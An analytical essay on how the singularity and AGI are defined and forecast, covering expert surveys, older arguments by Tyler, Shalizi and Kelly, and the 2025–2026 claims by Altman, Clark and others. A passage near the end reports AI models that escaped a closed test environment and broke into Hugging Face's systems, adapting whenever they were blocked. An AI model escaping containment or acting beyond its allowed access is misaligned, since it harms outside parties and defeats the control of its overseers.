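The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses a demanding definition of AGI. A system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among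 the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the date. If there is an 80 per cent chance of agreement by 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent and does not reach 50 per cent until later. Combining medians this way is rough, since the median answers may have come from different experts, but a headline of "AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel believes.

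| Event | What has to happen | What people could still be doing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's automated coder | AI can do all the coding at an AI company | Choosing research directions and judging results |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | AI carries out larger research projects by itself | Choosing the projects |
| Clark's successor | AI builds a better AI with no human involvement | Owning the company and supplying power and chips |
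| Anthropic's threshold | AI doubles the pace of progress | A large part of the research |
| Metaculus's general AI | One system passes four tests | All the research |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | Physical work, and any other work that employers keep for people |

Of these, only Clark's event would involve machines replacing people throughout AI research. The AGI event would make that possible, but employers would still have to make the change.

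AI research could also be automated long before other work. Chan and colleagues expect this because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because companies have a strong commercial motive and know their own methods better than anyone else's. They say that even full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously. They also mention that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If AI research is automated first, a forecast for general AI probably gives a latest date for that automation, but it doesn't show how much earlier it could happen.

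### Every task and every job

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence means "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

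In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. The second milestone should come no later than the first, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The newest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found a smaller gap between the two dates.

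| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey's newest edition, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large but suggests that the definitions and the form of the questions explain part of it. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a machine in a laboratory, while "occupation" makes them think of nurses, priests and trade unions. Both questions are about what machines could do, but it's hard to imagine every job ending without also imagining people resisting it.

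Each question went to only some of the respondents, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. But the two groups came from the same population, and a difference of 56 years is much larger than the changes in forecasts that make news. Between 2022 and 2024, for example, the forecast date for every task moved earlier by less than 20 years.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had reported the earlier dates, those for tasks, far more widely than the dates for occupations, and combined the two into a single estimate to avoid this imbalance. Combining them is sensible if the gap comes from noise in how people answer, but if the respondents understood the questions as being about different events, the combined date is not a forecast of either one.

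The sample has limits too. Portfolio reports that invitations to 19,874 addresses produced 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them from people who belonged in the survey. The survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less now at the conferences the sample came from. The answers were also well over a year old when they appeared, and most of the growth in automated AI research has happened since then.

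The same surveys include a question closer to the singularity. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and the earlier rounds, researchers rated how likely it was to be broadly correct that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About half gave this argument at least an even chance. Their answers don't forecast a date, because the argument doesn't include when AI systems will reach that point. A researcher could accept it and still expect machines to do nearly all research in 2150, or never. The word "broadly" also makes the answers hard to score. If progress became four times faster over eight years, researchers who accepted the argument and researchers who rejected it could both claim to have been right.

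### Panels of judges

People disagree even about whether these events have already happened. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself and then continuing with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26.2 per cent thought it already existed, 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9 per cent said it would never happen. The sample is small, but people who think the event has already happened and people who expect it in the 2040s are unlikely to have the same event in mind. In the same survey, 5.9 per cent said superintelligence already existed.

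A panel of judges can settle such disputes, using evidence and considering cases that the question writer didn't foresee. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method for AGI, and some question writers propose a standing "resolution council" for similar purposes.

When a panel will judge the outcome, however, experts are forecasting the panel's answers rather than the progress of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first gave a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" progress, and a blogger who writes as titotal helped to get this changed. The corrected result, quoted in the discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI has followed the "rapid" scenario. Every expert might be sure that exactly 23 panelists in a hundred will choose that scenario, because some of their colleagues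 are easily impressed. The average would then be 23 per cent, although no expert thought that the panel as a whole had any chance of choosing it.

Forecasters may also end up predicting one another. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* asks traders to choose among five worlds, from one where AI fizzles out to one where machines rule as "benevolent gods". Its creator admitted that it was "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and planned to use the market's own prices as a guide to the answer, unless they seemed mistaken or manipulated. A trader who wants to win should then bet on what the other traders will believe. At one point, traders gave the "benevolent gods" outcome a 34 per cent chance. This is evidence that people are willing to put numbers on the world after the singularity, but not that anything outside the market could prove them wrong.

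Judges do better when they have facts to examine and the forecast isn't about their own opinion. A panel judging AI research would need to see which work people did and which machines did, and companies hold most of that evidence. It would also need a definition written in advance, because a panel that meets in 2045 may be used to machines that would astonish a panel today.

### What a question would have to specify

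A usable question has to name an observable event. One possible question is "By the end of 2030, will an AI company produce two successive general models, each better than the one before, with no person doing research or engineering on either?" This requires Clark's event to happen twice, so that a single lucky success doesn't count.

The writer of the question still has to say what people may do without invalidating the result. They could reasonably own the company, pay for the computers and refuse permission to train a model, as long as they don't suggest changes to it. Someone must also choose the tests that decide whether a model is better, preferably an outsider and before the first model exists. A question about what a model "could produce", rather than what it "did produce", needs a trial in which the researchers stand aside.

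A few named judges with access to the company's records could then decide borderline cases, such as an engineer who restarted a crashed program. This would make everybody use the same rule, although dividing credit between people and machines would still be vague. Somebody who defines the singularity by pace would have to add a measure of progress and a length of time, as the five-year Manifold market does, and might drop the condition about people.

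The writer of a forecasting question also needs a rule for secrecy. A company could close the loop and tell nobody for months, and a question that depends on public evidence would meanwhile have the answer no. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, but the faster progress had begun around October 2025. The writer should say whether the date that counts is when the event happened or when outsiders learned of it.

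## Claims that the singularity has already begun

In 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, but they gave no criterion that others could use to check the claim. Two earlier claims of this kind are more clearly reasoned than most of the new ones. Tim Tyler, a programmer who writes about machine intelligence, argues that the intelligence explosion has been going on for a very long time, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity is already over.

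### An explosion without a starting date

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to set off the intelligence explosion. Tyler replies in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the explosion needs only an intelligent system that can change its own methods. He thinks people and machines working together already form such a system, which he calls "the man-machine symbiosis". Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. When Tyler learned to program, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory and spent much of his time saving space. Software now does that work, and also finds errors and tidies code.

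He expects machines to replace the human part of this partnership gradually. People would check the machines' code less and less often, so human involvement wouldn't end on any particular day. He also doubts that progress would speed up much once people were no longer involved, because machines would already be writing most of the code.

This doesn't follow. Suppose machines have cut a project from 100 days to ten, and human reviews take up nine of those ten. Removing the reviews makes the project ten times as fast again, which is as large a gain as all the earlier ones combined. Tyler may be right that people will leave gradually, but removing the last of their work could affect the speed of progress as much as removing all the rest.

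Tyler thinks the explosion began when evolution produced brains, which let animals try out actions in their heads. He quotes Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago, whereas the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Size and processing power aren't really comparable, but if we compare them anyway, doubling has become about ten million times as fast, and the change came with computers. That looks more like a break in the twentieth century than a single explosion lasting half a billion years.

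In a talk on how quickly machine intelligence might take off, Tyler points out that the first machine to improve itself will probably come from an existing organisation, such as Google. Since that organisation was already improving itself with people and computers, he asks what starting point should be used to time the takeoff.

In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler says he believes in the explosion but rejects the word "singularity" as marketing. Historians call great changes revolutions, and he sees no reason to treat this one differently. He adds that exponential growth is not singular, since mouse populations also grow exponentially when they find a pile of grain.

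### A singularity that ended in 1918

Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, identified the singularity with the industrial revolution and wrote that it was "over by the close of 1918". He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he supported it with a checklist of things that people expect of the singularity:

- Technology grows exponentially, and even geniuses fail to predict where it will go.
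- Human life, thought and society change profoundly.
- The old limits of space and time disappear.
- People embrace their fusion with machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems process information and control people.
- Those systems constantly expand.

He marks every item on the list as met. His examples of the inhuman systems are markets and modern bureaucracies, which he says treat even the people who make them up "like straw dogs".

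The checklist's claim that the singularity has already happened fits well with definitions based on the pace of change. Railways, telegraphs and factories changed ordinary life more than anything in the previous thousand years had, and nobody in 1750 could have described the world of 1918. The claim fits less well with Vinge's definition, which requires a greater-than-human mind to drive progress. Markets and bureaucracies calculate, but Shalizi himself describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

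Shalizi's closing date of 1918 is also doubtful. The economist Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides the history since 1750 into two stages. The British industrial revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the hundred and forty years that followed, to 2010, set the patterns that the human world is likely to grow into. On that account, the transformation continued for most of a century after 1918. Von Neumann, who grew up during Shalizi's singularity, evidently thought that something larger was still to come.

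If a singularity can be over without most people noticing, the term is no longer useful as a warning. The next acceleration may be much faster, as a defender of the pace definition could reply, but the definition would then need a numerical threshold, since "extremely fast" could describe technological change in either 1850 or 2050.

### Why the event always looks near

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that a steady exponential curve has no special point that could mark the singularity. The curve seems to have one only because of how people draw it.

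Suppose a quantity doubles every year and someone draws a chart that ends in year $T$, scaled so that the last value touches the top. The height of the curve $s$ years before the end is

$$\frac{2^{T-s}}{2^{T}} = 2^{-s}$$

The result does not depend on the end date $T$, so the curve has the same shape whenever the chart ends. Half of its height comes in the final year and 97 per cent in the final five, so it always appears to shoot upwards around the time the chart is drawn.

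Kelly's other example was a chart of Kurzweil's that showed major events in the history of life and technology arriving faster and faster. Both axes were logarithmic, and time was counted backwards from the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it seemed to show the singularity happening right then. Kelly observed that a similar chart drawn in 1800 would have shown it happening in 1800.

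Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot validly be extended. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but denied that this makes every point on the curve equally important. When the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and that growth changed the world.

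Kurzweil is right that a point on the curve may be important because of something outside the curve, such as the number of people whose lives it affects. But someone then has to specify which effects matter and how large they must be, and he doesn't do so in his reply.

Kelly's argument doesn't apply to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, because such a curve approaches the same date no matter where the chart ends. It also doesn't apply to the definition based on whether humans or machines produce the technology, because machines could overtake human designers at a definite time even if every curve stayed smooth, as they do in Sandberg's linear model.

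Kelly also argued that people can't perceive such a transition while they are in it. He imagines a caveman announcing to others around a fire that they are all talking, and the others asking what he means. If Kelly is right, neither the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 nor the critics who denied it could have known whether it had begun.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman used Kelly's point about curves, writing that the climb of technology "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Kelly had concluded from this that the singularity is meaningless, but Altman concluded that it "happens bit by bit" and that people were already living through it.

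Sam Altman opened his essay "The Gentle Singularity" with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As evidence, he cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive, and he predicted that AI tools would help people build better AI. He acknowledged that this wasn't the same as an AI system updating its own code without people, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that humanity was "close to building" superintelligence, so he evidently didn't think it existed yet.

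Altman went on to make predictions, even though the phrase "event horizon" suggests a limit on prediction. He expected robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He found it hard to imagine what science would have discovered by 2035, but that is a much narrower limit than the phrase suggests.

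The payments company Stripe gave the most exact date. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), a recording from Stripe's conference, co-founder Collison said that the company had "kind of arbitrarily decided that the singularity started on January 1st". That made the day of the conversation, 29 April, day 119 of the singularity. Altman replied that this was a reasonable enough guess and added, "I won't fight it."

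Collison's evidence was that some of Stripe's measures "went parabolic" around the turn of the year, meaning that they began to rise more steeply. Altman thought AI models had crossed some threshold at about that time, especially in coding. A payments company might well notice if AI suddenly helped more people to start businesses. But Collison gave no numbers, and one company's figures can't show that technical progress as a whole has changed.

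In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity, so he was saying that it was near. Shivam also cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. That is a different claim, because machines could match people at everything without speeding up progress.

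On 22 July, Elon Musk posted only "We are in the Singularity" and a link, without defining the term. Three days later, Altman said in a podcast interview titled *How to Start a Startup* that "we're now, like, in the singularity". He said it was the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way".

News outlets had to supply their own definitions of the singularity when they reported Sam Altman's claim that it had arrived, and these definitions were quite different. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined it as the point at which progress accelerates beyond people's ability to predict or control it reliably.

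Jack Clark gave the fullest argument in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He published the text in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He defines the singularity as AI drastically increasing the pace of scientific and technical progress, until people find it hard to keep up, and says, "The singularity is here." As evidence, he cites AI systems that have proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment. He adds that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

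Clark's evidence doesn't quite match his definition. He lists discoveries that AI contributed to, but he doesn't measure whether science as a whole has sped up. He expects that speed-up "in the coming years", and he describes the discoveries as the first signs that AI may be capable of science at the frontier. By his definition, then, most of the singularity lies ahead, and the evidence from 2026 is a reason to expect it. He describes this more accurately in his introduction to the lecture, as "the early stages of the singularity".

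Clark quotes Vinge's sentence about greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, but he doesn't claim that such an intelligence exists. In May, he had written in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that people "might soon" build an AI able to develop its own successor. The two statements are compatible if the singularity is defined by the pace of progress, but not if it begins when machines take over the designing. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark also said in the lecture that every human scientist would become more powerful by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts, which would leave people running the research.

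Anthropic's economists had modelled an extreme scenario for him, in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43 per cent in four years, or

$$\left(\frac{44}{30.77}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 9.4\%$$

a year. It would be astonishing for a rich country, but China's economy grew about that fast for three decades and nobody called it a singularity. China was largely catching up with technology that already existed, which is easier than inventing it. Still, the comparison suggests that even an extreme scenario for 2030 needn't look like a break in history.

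Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, finds that Silicon Valley's leaders share the idea that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. But for a very long time, few doctors have been able to read everything published in their own field. If failing to keep up is enough, the singularity began long ago. Otherwise, anyone who claims it has begun needs to specify what people must now be failing to do.

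### What the critics replied

Shivam collects comments that several researchers made to Business Insider after Altman's interview. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the threshold had not been met and that he didn't think Altman believed it had. He pointed out that Altman had recently spoken of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good objection if the singularity requires machines to do the research, but not if faster progress is enough.

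Roman Yampolskiy rejected that weaker requirement: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He could hold this view even if he agreed with Altman about every measurement.

Shivam reports one measurement that shows how easily a trend can mislead. Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next frontier model followed after 186 days, and the one after that took 73. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. If that had continued, the remaining gaps would have added up to

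$$73 \times \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 49 \text{ days}$$

and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged roughly 60 days across 2026. Companies also choose when to call something a new model, so release dates are weak evidence about progress in either direction.

Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, because people inside may be unable to tell when they crossed the edge. The comparison also fits because an event horizon is the boundary from which nothing ever escapes, so its exact position depends on what happens later. Similarly, if governments stopped AI development in 2027 and never allowed it to resume, few people would say that the singularity began in 2026. Collison seems to recognize this. Rational Optimist Society's *Has the singularity begun?* quotes him as saying that the first quarter of 2026 "will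 be looked back upon" as the first quarter of the singularity.

Bostrom thought current systems showed only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. That would limit a single model, but a line of models could still improve if each one helped to train the next.

The economist Ajay Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they seem to have comes from the people who set their objectives. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment that fits this view, in which people chose an open-ended safety problem and wrote the scoring rules for the AI agents working on it. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, whereas two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But if human-set purposes rule out a singularity, Good's docile machine could not cause one.

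Only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman. In his view, AI had already "slipped from our control". He cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days by the attacker, which changed tactics whenever something blocked it.

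Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought the models were still pursuing the test score they had been given as a goal and had not chosen a goal of their own. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, added that a person at OpenAI launched the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Both points weaken the incident as evidence of a singularity, but they are less reassuring about control, because a machine can escape control while doing exactly what someone asked for, and people will make mistakes with safeguards again.

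Marcus complains that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he tries several definitions himself. He argues that growth isn't beyond human control, since people can still switch AI off. People also haven't merged with AI as Kurzweil describes, they can still look ahead, and no one has built Good's ultraintelligent machine. He also mentions companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then hired people again. Those cases are relevant to the wider economy, but they don't show whether machines are taking over research inside a few AI companies.

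Some people far more alarmed than Marcus also place the decisive change in the future. In the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research.

### The claims under each definition

The table tests each claim against the three kinds of definition, with change that transforms human life as the standard for pace.

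| Claim | Definition implied | Evidence offered | By producer | By pace | By prediction limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler: the explosion is under way | People and machines improve themselves together | Computers in chip design and programming | No: people still take part | No: he describes gradual change | No: he thinks forecasts are improving |
| Shalizi: it ended by 1918 | Pace, with loss of foresight | The industrial revolution | No: markets and bureaucracies aren't minds | Yes, compared with earlier history | Yes, for people who lived before it |
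| Altman, June 2025: "the takeoff has started" | Gradual self-improvement | Scientists' reports of higher productivity | No: researchers were using AI as a tool | Not yet | No: he describes life in the 2030s |
| Collison: it began on 1 January 2026 | Pace | Stripe's measures | No | Not shown by one company's figures | No: companies still plan years ahead |
| Hassabis, May 2026: "foothills" | None stated | Progress of AI agents | Not yet, as he implies | Not yet, as he implies | Not yet, as he implies |
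| Musk, July 2026: "in the Singularity" | None stated | None in the post | No | Not yet | Not shown |
| Altman, July 2026: "in the singularity" | None stated | None in the quoted remarks | No | Not yet | Not shown |
| Barrat, July 2026: he agrees with Altman | Loss of human control | The attack on Hugging Face | No: people set the objective | Not shown by one attack | Not shown by one attack |
| Clark, October 2026: "The singularity is here" | Pace | Discoveries made with AI's help | No: people still supervise | Not yet: he expects the speed-up in coming years | No: he forecasts what will follow |

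The prediction limit column is the hardest to fill in. Tyler argues that different things become unpredictable over different lengths of time, and that the horizon moves away as people approach it. For example, in the same conversation in which Altman accepted 1 January as the start of the singularity, he said that OpenAI had signed 20-year agreements for power and land but had clear product plans for only the next two years. He could foresee a need for electricity in 2046 without knowing what it would power, so whether this counts as a limit depends on whether someone wants to predict OpenAI's electricity needs or its products.

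### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

If both sides of a dispute expect the same things to happen, they disagree only about the word "singularity". Kelly and Kurzweil agree that technology grows smoothly and that no single date stands out, and differ mostly over whether the result deserves a dramatic name. Russell doesn't think he and Altman disagree at all about what AI can do. Shalizi could persuade everyone that the industrial revolution was a singularity without changing what they expect in the next ten years.

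Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Barrat and Marcus disagree about whether people can still control AI systems, and further incidents will provide evidence on that question. A laboratory could test Bostrom's claim about continual learning by building a system that keeps learning and checking whether its self-improvement speeds up. Tyler's belief that progress won't jump when people leave the process conflicts with the arithmetic of bottlenecks, and only a system that improves itself with almost no human involvement would show which is right.

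Agrawal's objection is harder to classify because it involves both fact and definition. Whether AI systems want anything is partly a factual question about how they behave when nobody has given them a task. But requiring that a machine have wants of its own to bring about a singularity is a choice about how to define the word, and no experiment could show that this definition is right.

Clark's lecture contains the most useful of these factual claims. He says that research productivity has been falling for half a century, with more and more scientists needed to find new ideas, and that AI is about to reverse this. If each new drug or material still takes as much human research in 2030 as it did in 2026, he will have been wrong, however the singularity is defined.
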